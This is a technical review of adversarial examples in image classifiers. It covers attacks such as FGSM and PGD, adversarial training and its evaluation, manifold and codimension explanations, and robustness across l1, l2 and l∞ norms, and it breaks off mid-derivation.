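# The geometry of adversarial examples and hypersphere embeddings in robust classifiers

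## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the classifier labelled the original correctly. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to see. With ordinary training, almost every image that a classifier labels correctly has an adversarial example close to it. More than a decade of work has reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

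Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of the data. In their account, natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images, and a classifier can be right everywhere on that part but wrong a very short distance off it. Others try to make classifiers harder to fool by placing the network's representations of its inputs on a sphere, so that the label depends only on angles.

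### From input to label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

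Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, write a neural classifier as

f(x) = softmax(Wᵀz + b).

The network's hidden layers turn the input x into a feature vector z, the output of the last hidden layer. The final linear layer has a weight vector W_l and a bias b_l for each class l, and computes a score W_l·z + b_l, called a logit. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. It preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

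The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. In the space of feature vectors z, the boundary between classes i and j is flat, because the two logits are equal when (W_i − W_j)·z + b_i − b_j = 0, which is the equation of a hyperplane. In input space, the boundary can have almost any shape because the layers that compute z are nonlinear.

### The first reports, and how to measure a small change

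In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that the network assigns l to x + r and every pixel stays within its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it by using a general-purpose optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the label l. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search found a changed image that a person could hardly tell from the original. With AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, they altered randomly chosen pictures so that the network labelled them as ostriches.

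Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1, the digits became almost unreadable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. These changes also carried over from one network to another. Those computed against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a smaller network on 20.3% of digits, while larger random noise fooled the smaller network on none. Classifiers with no hidden layer were vulnerable too.

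Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change by its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. Much later work uses the l∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, so an attacker limited in l∞ may alter every pixel slightly. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixes the budgets that most papers now use, which are 8/255 in l∞ (eight of the 255 steps of brightness) or 0.5 in l2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l∞ on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

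Researchers choose ε so that permitted changes should not alter an image's true label, and they mostly don't. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people labelling attacked CIFAR-10 images scored around 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original label. A classifier that scored 100% on such a test would be matching some labels that are no longer correct.

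### The linear case

A classifier with no hidden layers shows how small changes can add up. With two classes, it computes a score w·x + b that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The boundary is the plane where the score is zero.

An attacker limited in l2 does best by moving straight towards the plane, along w. A step of length t in that direction changes the score by t‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w, so the l2 distance from x to the boundary is

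|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

An attacker with an l∞ limit of ε changes the score the most by moving every coordinate by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. Each coordinate then changes the score by ε|w_i|, for a total of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the l1 norm) is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack succeeds when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds |w·x + b|.

Now suppose that all n weights are equally large and that w has length one. Then ‖w‖₁ = √n. Put an image at l2 distance 1 from the boundary, so that its score is 1, and let the number of dimensions grow:

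| Input | Dimensions n | ‖w‖₁ | Score change at ε = 8/255 | Change per coordinate that reaches the boundary, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 10 × 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.31 | 25.5 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 0.88 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 4.6 |
| Colour, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 | 0.66 |

An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 8/255 fails in the first two rows. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that limit is nearly twice what the attack needs, and in the last row a change of less than one brightness level per coordinate is enough. Random noise does not become more effective as the number of dimensions grows. If each coordinate moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by ε‖w‖₂, about 0.03 in every row. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same gap between chosen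 and random changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this linear explanation of adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that modern networks are built from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and that a nearly linear function of many inputs has the weakness shown in the table. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their simplest test used a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after an l∞ change of 0.25. They justified allowing such a large change by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

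Goodfellow and colleagues also used this explanation to account for why adversarial examples carry over between models, arguing that models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A model that responds only near stored reference points agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Much of the transfer, but not all of it, therefore appears to come from linear behavior.

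Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then found evidence against it for deep networks. It tested the explanation's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. The two images lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the network was markedly less linear in the attack direction than in random ones.

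The table shows vulnerability growing with dimension because it adds dimensions while holding each digit's distance from the boundary at 1. Enlarging every 28 by 28 digit to 56 by 56 by repeating pixels also adds dimensions, but it doesn't make the attack easier. For a weight vector of length one, ‖w‖₁ doubles, but so does each digit's distance from the boundary. Extra dimensions make a classifier more vulnerable when they add coordinates the attacker can change but don't move the classes further apart.

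### Attacks, adversarial training and tests

For a network with hidden layers no formula gives the best attack, but the linear recipe still works as an approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient only once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and after any step that exceeds the allowed perturbation size, it projects the result back within the limit. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface, which FGSM cannot.

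Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner problem is to find the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on an image x with label y. The outer problem is to adjust the network's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the changed images. In practice, training alternates between the two on each batch, using PGD to approximate the inner maximum.

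How well adversarial training protects a classifier depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM and cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, FGSM training produces networks that fit FGSM's narrow set of changes and have no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD gave better but still partial protection. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 45.8% of test images correctly after a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of unchanged test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

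The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally the figure would cover every permitted change. Computing that is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers measure accuracy under a particular attack instead. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a poor attack makes a vulnerable model look robust.

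Many published defences scored well because the attacks used to test them failed. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute the failures of PGD partly to its fixed step size and partly to the loss it usually maximises, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When a network's logits are very large, this probability can be so close to one that the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all logits by a positive constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it made PGD effective again against one CIFAR-10 defence.

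Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to evaluate robustness more reliably. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth queries the model without using gradients. They tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

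They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. But it does not suit every model. Classifiers that use randomness, or whose gradients are zero by design, can defeat standard attacks without being robust. Croce and colleagues call for testing these with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

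By this measure the problem remains open. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under l2 attack. For the leaderboard's 98 defended models at the l∞ budget of 8/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports average accuracy of 87.49% on unchanged images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively.

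### Distances between inputs, angles between features

An attacker can move an input only a limited distance. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) therefore measure the robustness of a decision boundary by its smallest distance from the data in input space. They attribute classifiers' vulnerability to codimension, the difference between the dimension of the input space and the dimension of the data.

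The label, on the other hand, depends on the feature vector. Leaving out the constant b_l, Pang and colleagues write each logit as

W_l·z = ‖W_l‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_l,

where θ_l is the angle between the feature vector and the vector for class l. Stretching z multiplies all the logits by the same factor and changes no label. If the class vectors have equal lengths as well, the smallest angle wins. Hypersphere embedding makes this explicit by scaling features and class vectors to length one, and it usually adds a training penalty that demands wider angles between classes.

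When an input moves by ε, its feature vector can move by at most ε times the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network stretches distances. Suppose that the features of a cat photograph must turn by 45 degrees before the label changes. On a sphere of radius one, that is a straight-line distance of about 0.77. If the network never stretches distances, an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can't change the label. If it stretches them up to a hundredfold, a change of 0.008 may be enough, even though the angle is still 45 degrees. Training that widens the angle between cats and dogs determines where the features of the training photographs lie, but an attacker can use the inputs around those photographs, where the features may change much faster.

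## Data manifolds, codimension and the space around the data

Describing how a classifier behaves around its data requires a definition of the space around the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take their definitions from manifold reconstruction, a branch of computational geometry that studies how to recover a curve or surface from points sampled on it.

### Class manifolds and the decision axis

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as a curve looks like a straight line and a surface looks like a plane. Its dimension k is the number of independent directions a point can move in without leaving it, which is one for a curve and two for a surface. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on manifolds of much lower dimension than the input space. For example, a handwritten 7 can lean, stretch or thicken and still be a 7, but changing the image's 784 pixels independently almost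 never produces a digit.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give each class i its own manifold M_i in a d-dimensional input space. The data manifold M is the union of these class manifolds. If M has dimension k, its codimension is d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the data perpendicular to M. These are called normal directions. Directions that run along M are called tangent directions.

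The best possible boundary between the classes is the decision axis, which can be defined by growing a ball around each point in the input space until the ball touches the data. For nearly every point, the ball touches only one class manifold. The decision axis is the set of points for which it touches two or more at the same moment.

If two classes don't intersect, every path from one to the other must cross the decision axis, the set of points equally far from both. The path starts at distance zero from the first class and a positive distance from the second, and it ends with the two reversed. Both distances change continuously, so they must be equal somewhere in between. No other boundary between the classes stays farther from the data.

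The reach of a boundary is its smallest distance from the data manifold. If the closest points of two classes are 2 apart, the reach of their decision axis is 1. These distances depend on the norm, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a boundary optimal in l∞ can be far from optimal in l2.

### The neighbourhood of the data

An attacker with a budget of ε can reach any point within ε of the data. Together these points form the tubular neighbourhood of M:

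M^ε = {x : the distance from x to M is at most ε}.

An adversarial example is a point within ε of class manifold M_i that the classifier gives a label other than i. The attacker may start from any point on the data manifold, not only from test images, so a robust classifier has to be right everywhere in M^ε. When ε is smaller than the reach of the decision axis, the decision axis is itself a boundary that achieves this.

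Two concentric circles illustrate the definitions. The inner circle, of radius 1, is one class and the outer circle, of radius 3, is the other. In the plane, the decision axis is the circle of radius 2, and its reach is 1. At a budget of 1.5, the two neighbourhoods overlap, and no classifier can be right about both classes in the overlap. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the best possible accuracy, for points spread evenly over the whole neighbourhood, is one minus half the overlap's share of the volume. For the circles, this is about 90%.

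The same circles can also lie flat in a plane within three-dimensional space. A point at height h above the plane and horizontal distance ρ from the centre has squared distance (ρ − 1)² + h² from the inner circle and (ρ − 3)² + h² from the outer one. Both include h², so they are equal when ρ = 2, whatever the height, and the decision axis becomes a cylinder of radius 2. Adding more dimensions only adds more terms to h², so the reach stays at 1 in a space of any dimension. The task does not become harder either, because a perfectly robust classifier can compute ρ and ignore every other coordinate.

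The neighbourhood, however, gains a dimension whenever the input space does. In two dimensions, the inner circle has no area, but its neighbourhood at ε = 0.5 is a ring with area 2π. In three dimensions, the neighbourhood is a solid doughnut. In d dimensions, it contains a full d-dimensional ball around every data point, because the attacker may move in any direction. The data are still one-dimensional, so they have no d-dimensional volume.

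When the codimension is high, most of the volume of the neighbourhood M^ε lies far from the data. The share within ε/2 of the circle is one half at codimension 1 and about 0.1% at codimension 10. A classifier can therefore be right on every data point and in a thin layer around the data but wrong in nearly all of M^ε.

Such a classifier is easy to write down. Let its score be

ρ² − 4 + (the sum of all coordinates other than the two in the plane),

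with a negative score meaning the inner circle. Every data point has zeros in the extra coordinates, so the score is −3 everywhere on the inner circle and 5 everywhere on the outer one, and the classifier makes no mistakes. But an attacker who starts on the inner circle can raise the score to zero by increasing all the extra coordinates equally. With d − 2 of them, this takes a change of l2 length 3/√(d − 2). That is 1 at codimension 10, 0.30 at codimension 100 and 0.13 at codimension 500. No amount of data from the two circles would expose the fault, because the unwanted terms are always zero there.

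### The CIRCLES experiment

This example shows that a classifier can have the fault, but it doesn't show that training produces it. To find out what training does, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a dataset called CIRCLES from these two circles and placed it in spaces of increasing dimension. They drew 1,000 random points on each circle for training and as many for testing. That is very dense sampling for a curve, with neighbouring points on average about 0.006 apart on the inner circle and 0.019 apart on the outer one.

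They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which could easily represent a nearly perfect robust boundary. They attacked it with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. BIM took 30 steps of length 0.05. Both attacks used the l2 norm, so each step followed the gradient rather than the signs of its coordinates. The results are averages over 20 retrainings.

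Under both attacks, robustness fell steadily as codimension rose. It also fell when they replaced the optimizer Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, although the results with gradient descent varied less from one retraining to the next. In a separate test, they trained networks on the circles in three dimensions and drew slices of the boundary at heights from −5 to 5. All the training data lay at height zero, so the boundary's shape at other heights depended on the network and how they trained it.

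A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, labelled the adversarial examples made against the networks almost perfectly at every codimension and budget tested. This result alone doesn't show that it would resist an attack designed for it. But moving a point perpendicular to the plane adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, as it did with the two circles, so its closest training point and its label stay the same however many extra dimensions there are.

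High codimension therefore gives a classifier room for errors but doesn't cause them by itself. On the same data in the same space, the networks were vulnerable while nearest neighbour was robust. The difference came from where each method put its decision boundary in regions without data. For networks, that depends on how training shapes the function there.

CIRCLES also can't separate the effect of codimension from that of input dimension, because the circles always have dimension 1 and each added input dimension raises the codimension by one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present codimension as an alternative to earlier explanations based on input dimension, but this experiment is consistent with both. Low codimension doesn't guarantee robustness. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports errors on concentric spheres in a 500-dimensional space, where the codimension is 1, found by an attack that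 moves only along the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note, however, that the training data covered those spheres sparsely.

### Which way the perturbations point

If networks make errors in the empty space around the data, adversarial perturbations should point away from the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on CIRCLES by computing FGSM perturbations of length 1 and measuring the angle between each one and the normal space, the set of all directions normal to the manifold at the starting point. Nearly all the angles were below 20 degrees, and most were below 10.

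They did not compare these results with chance, although the comparison matters in high dimensions. A circle has only one tangent direction at each point. In a space of 501 dimensions, a random direction typically has less than 5% of its length along that tangent, so it almost always lies close to the normal space. The last column below gives the share of random directions that would pass the same test, calculated from the geometry alone.

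| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations point off the circle far more often than random directions do. The difference is small at codimension 100 and reverses at 500, where 7% of FGSM perturbations lie more than 10 degrees from the normal space, compared with about 0.01% of random directions. The measurement is therefore weakest as evidence at the high codimensions that the theory is meant to explain.

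The normal space also includes both a direction within the plane, straight towards or away from the other circle, and directions that lead out of the plane. At codimension 1 the only normal direction is the one within the plane, and a good classifier's gradient should point along it, because moving along the circle never changes the correct label. A perturbation can therefore make a small angle with the normal space whether it is aimed at the other class or leaves the plane of the data. Measuring how much of each perturbation lies outside the plane would have tested the theory more directly.

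Adversarial perturbations of images may also leave the data manifold at nearly a right angle just by chance. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) examined adversarial examples on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Some background pixels in EMNIST are the same in every image, so altering one of them moves an image off the manifold. The study projected each adversarial example to the nearest point on the manifold and almost always got the original image, which means the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. But if the manifold has about 10 dimensions in a space of 784, a random perturbation would also leave at nearly a right angle, with only about 11% of its length along the manifold.

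*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) addresses this problem for natural images by splitting each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part off it, then comparing the ratio of their sizes with the ratio expected by chance. It also measures how much each part contributes to the change in the network's output. In all three cases tested, the part along the manifold contributed very little. These contributions are better evidence than an angle because they measure the perturbation's effect on the classification. They still depend on an estimate of the manifold around each image, since nobody knows the true one.

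These results concern attacks that could move in any direction, for which the easiest directions may be those off the data manifold. Attacks that have to stay close to the data can also succeed. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) used two methods to approximate adversarial examples on the manifold and found that these examples fooled networks more often than off-manifold ones did.

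### How well real images fit the assumptions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's framework assumes that the data have low dimension, that the class manifolds don't meet, that every data point lies exactly on its manifold and its label is certain, and, for CIRCLES, that the training set covers the manifolds densely. Real images satisfy some of these assumptions much better than others.

The claim that image data has low dimension has the most support. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated the dimension of seven image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, from the distances between neighbouring images. Every estimate was far below the number of pixels. The paper also tested the method on synthetic dog pictures from an image generator with only 10 free inputs, and the estimates settled at around 10.

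The exact dimension is much less certain. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects earlier estimates for MNIST that range from 5 to 13. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between about 8 and 15, but the eighth gave 85. That estimator also gave 26 for pictures of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways (two for camera position and one for light), so 85 is probably too high as well. The disagreement hardly matters for the codimension of MNIST, which ranges from 699 (784 − 85) to 779 (784 − 5) on these estimates and is always larger than the highest value in the angle measurement.

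The assumption of separate, noise-free classes is an idealization. A photograph can show both a cat and a dog, and camera noise moves every photograph slightly off any smooth manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove in a further theorem that nearest neighbour remains robust if the training points lie a small distance off their manifolds. Their tests on MNIST suggest that large budgets bring the neighbourhoods of real classes together. An attack designed for nearest neighbour altered a 0 until, in their judgement, most people would read it as an 8. An adversarially trained network still labelled it a 0, with 0.91 confidence. At such a budget, the changed image lies close to both classes, and keeping the original label is arguably wrong.

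Real data differ most from CIRCLES in how densely they cover the manifold. A thousand points cover a circle well, but the number needed for the same spacing rises exponentially with the dimension of the manifold. If MNIST's 60,000 training images were arranged in a regular grid on a 10-dimensional manifold, there would be only about three along each direction. Matching the circle's thousand points in every direction would take 10³⁰ images. A classifier trained on real data therefore also has to interpolate between widely spaced points along the manifold, and some of its adversarial examples may come from those gaps rather than from high codimension. CIRCLES deliberately rules out this possibility, so it isolates the effect of codimension but is a poor guide to how much of the vulnerability on real images that effect explains.

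### From one distance to a distribution

Reach is a worst-case measure, so a boundary that comes within 0.5 of a single data point has the same reach as one that comes within 0.5 of all of them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) replaces the smallest distance with a distribution of distances over the data manifold.

Huang starts with a score that is positive when the classifier gives the correct label, such as the correct class's logit minus the largest of the other logits. The escape energy φ(x) of a data point x is the smallest budget an attacker needs to move x to the boundary, where the score is zero. The vulnerable mass at budget δ is the share of the data with φ(x) ≤ δ. If an ordinary norm is the only limit on the attacker's changes, the smallest escape energy in the data is the reach of the classifier's boundary in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's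 sense, and the vulnerable mass is the share of correctly classified data that a perfect attack could make the classifier mislabel.

In the two-circle example, boundaries with the same reach can have different vulnerable mass. Suppose one classifier's boundary is a circle of radius 1.5 around the common centre, and another's is a circle of radius 2 whose centre is 0.5 to one side. Both boundaries have a reach of 0.5. At a budget of 0.51, the first classifier can be fooled on the whole inner circle, which is half the data if the classes are equally common. The second can be fooled only near one point on each circle, about 7% of the data. Vulnerable mass is not new, since Huang identifies it with the failures on the familiar curve of robust accuracy against budget, but it gives Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's framework a way to describe partial robustness.

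Huang also distinguishes whether a short route to the boundary exists from whether an attack can find it. Under the theory's assumptions, each step of an attack reduces the escape energy by at least the step's length times a rate. This rate depends on how steeply the escape energy falls and on the cosine of the angle between the attack's direction and the direction of steepest descent. At 60 degrees, the guaranteed reduction is half what it would be at zero. An attack that follows a misleading gradient may therefore need a much larger change to the input than the smallest one that would reach the boundary.

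The main result on vulnerable mass describes how fast it grows. When the budget rises from δ to δ + t, with t small, a region of the data in which the escape energy behaves uniformly adds vulnerable mass of order t^γ, where

γ = (m − d_λ) / β_λ.

The dimension of the data manifold is m, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call k. The number of tangent directions in which the escape energy is flat to first order is d_λ, and β_λ is the power with which the energy rises in the other directions. In the ordinary case, the energy rises linearly in one direction and is flat to first order in the rest, so d_λ = m − 1, β_λ = 1 and γ = 1. Doubling a small increase in the budget then roughly doubles the added mass.

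Huang derives these results from twelve regularity assumptions, without experiments, so it is unclear how well they describe trained networks. Codimension has a narrower role in them than the 2018 framework might suggest. Neither the input dimension nor the codimension appears in the exponent. Extra dimensions can increase the vulnerable mass only by changing the escape energies, which happens when training leaves the boundary closer to the data.

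## What a robust boundary costs in norms, samples and network size

A robust boundary has to stay more than ε away from the data in every direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved several theorems relating this requirement to the choice of norm, the number of training points and the size of the network. Most of the proofs use concentric spheres and parallel planes, where the distances have exact formulas.

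### Concentric spheres in two norms

The decision axis of two concentric spheres is the set of points equally far from both. In l2, it is the sphere halfway between them. In l∞, it has a different shape because an l∞ ball is a cube, and a cube's corners in d dimensions are √d times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces. The theorem and its proof use different conventions for d, so d here always means the dimension of the input space.

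To find a point on the l∞ axis, rest a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. If the inner sphere has radius r₁ and the cube has half-width Δ, the pole is at (0, …, 0, r₁), the cube's centre is at (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ), and one upper corner is at (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ). This corner lies on the outer sphere, of radius r₂, when

(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂².

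Expanding the square gives (d + 3)Δ² + 4r₁Δ + r₁² − r₂² = 0, and the positive solution is

Δ = [−2r₁ + √(4r₁² + (d + 3)(r₂² − r₁²))] / (d + 3).

The centre of this cube is at l∞ distance Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the l∞ decision axis. It is also directly above the pole, so its l2 distance from the inner sphere is at most Δ. For radii 1 and 3, the values are:

| Input dimension d | Δ, distance from the pole to the l∞ axis | Distance from the pole to the l2 axis |
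|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.05 | 1 |

For large d, Δ is close to 2.83/√d. In a space with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10's, if a classifier's boundary is the l∞ axis, an l2 attacker starting at the pole needs a change of only 0.05, a twentieth of what the l2 axis would require. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks with a loss designed to give provable l∞ robustness, but their resistance to l2 attacks fell as the dimension rose.

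Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the theorem to explain a result on MNIST. Schott and colleagues (2018) had attacked the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against l∞ changes. Its accuracy fell to 35% under l2 attack and to 0% under l0 attack, which limits only how many pixels change. Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to l∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had done exactly what it was trained to do, and that the models Schott and colleagues proposed instead had the same weakness. One of these models had 80% accuracy under l2 attack and 8% under l∞ attack, and another had 77% under l∞ attack and 39% under l2 attack.

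From the theorem they conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, and they say that better l∞ robustness requires losing some l2 robustness. The spheres don't establish this if robustness means reach, the smallest distance from the data to the boundary. The sphere of radius 2 has the best possible l2 reach, which is 1. Two points at l2 distance 1 must differ by at least 1/√d in some coordinate, so its l∞ reach is at least 1/√d. No boundary can have a larger l∞ reach, because the two data spheres are only 2/√d apart in l∞ along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal. The sphere of radius 2 therefore has the best possible reach in both norms.

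Some individual points are farther in l∞ distance from the l∞ axis than from the sphere of radius 2. In 100 dimensions, the north pole of the outer sphere is 1.74 from the axis but only 1 from that sphere. Training for l∞ robustness can thus lead to a boundary with weak l2 robustness, but it doesn't have to in this example.

### Several norms in trained networks

A robustness guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends its l2 theorems to l∞ and l1 by rescaling the perturbation budget by a factor of at most √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. A guarantee against all l∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers all l2 changes only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

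Trained networks do much better in l2 than this guarantee. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only against l∞ changes of up to 8/255. It labelled 48.1% of test images correctly under l∞ attack and 59.8% under l2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Accuracy fell to 7.7% under attack with a budget of 12 in the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. That budget lets an attacker change twelve coordinates from 0 to 1, whereas the network was trained against slight changes to all 3,072.

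Croce and Hein repaired most of this with three more passes through the training data, alternating between l1 and l∞ attacks. Accuracy rose to 48.7% under l1 attack and 68.1% under l2 attack, but fell from 48.1% to 44.3% under l∞ attack. The union accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks, rose from 7.7% to 42.2%.

Croce and Hein left out l2 attacks for a geometric reason. If a flat boundary misses both the l1 ball and the l∞ ball around an image, it also misses their convex hull, which includes every point on a line segment between the balls and is much larger than the balls themselves. With the CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest l2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of about 0.22. The largest that fits inside the convex hull has a radius of about 0.61 by their formula, which exceeds the usual l2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier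 that resists the l1 and l∞ attacks therefore also resists the l2 attack. Croce and Hein conjecture that this holds approximately for ReLU networks. The units in these networks pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network computes a linear function within each of many regions of the input space.

The conflict between l1 and l∞ is harder to avoid. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that a single pass of training on l1 examples removes much of an l∞-trained network's robustness to l∞ attacks. For images the network still classifies correctly under l∞ attack, they added a penalty that keeps its predictions on l1 examples close to its predictions on l∞ examples. This raised union accuracy to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network scored 54.7% under l∞ attack, which was the hardest of the three for it, so it classified nearly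 all of those images correctly under the other two attacks.

Results like these depend heavily on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network from scratch, union accuracy was 44.6% with an l2 budget of 0.5 and 37.1% with one of 1.5. *S2O* (2026) extends their method with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets, including the one with the l2 budget of 1.5.

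Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one network against l1 attacks and another against l∞ attacks, then find a path of intermediate networks between them along which the loss stays low. They take four sets of weights for the most sensitive layers from that path, and a small router chooses one set for each input. They report union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, each about two points above the best method they compared. On CIFAR-100, their network scores 58.3% on unchanged images and 19.7% under l∞ attack alone, so l∞ attacks account for most of the drop in accuracy, and requiring resistance to all three norms lowers it by only about 1.5 points more.

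### How densely the training points must lie

The theorems on sample size compare nearest neighbour with an idealized form of adversarial training, called the ball learner here. The ball learner labels every point correctly within a ball of radius R around each training point, where R is the reach of the decision axis, and may give any label elsewhere.

A training set is a δ-cover if every point of the data manifold has a training point within distance δ. A smaller δ means a denser training set. Now let an attacker move a data point by at most ε, to a point q. The manifold of the correct class is at most ε away from q, and the closest point on it has a training point within δ, so q is at most ε + δ from a training point with the correct label. The classes are at least 2R apart, so q is at least 2R − ε from every training point with a wrong label. Nearest neighbour is certain to be right when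 ε + δ is smaller than 2R − ε, which gives

δ < 2(R − ε).

The ball learner is certain to be right only if q falls inside one of its balls. That requires ε + δ ≤ R, or

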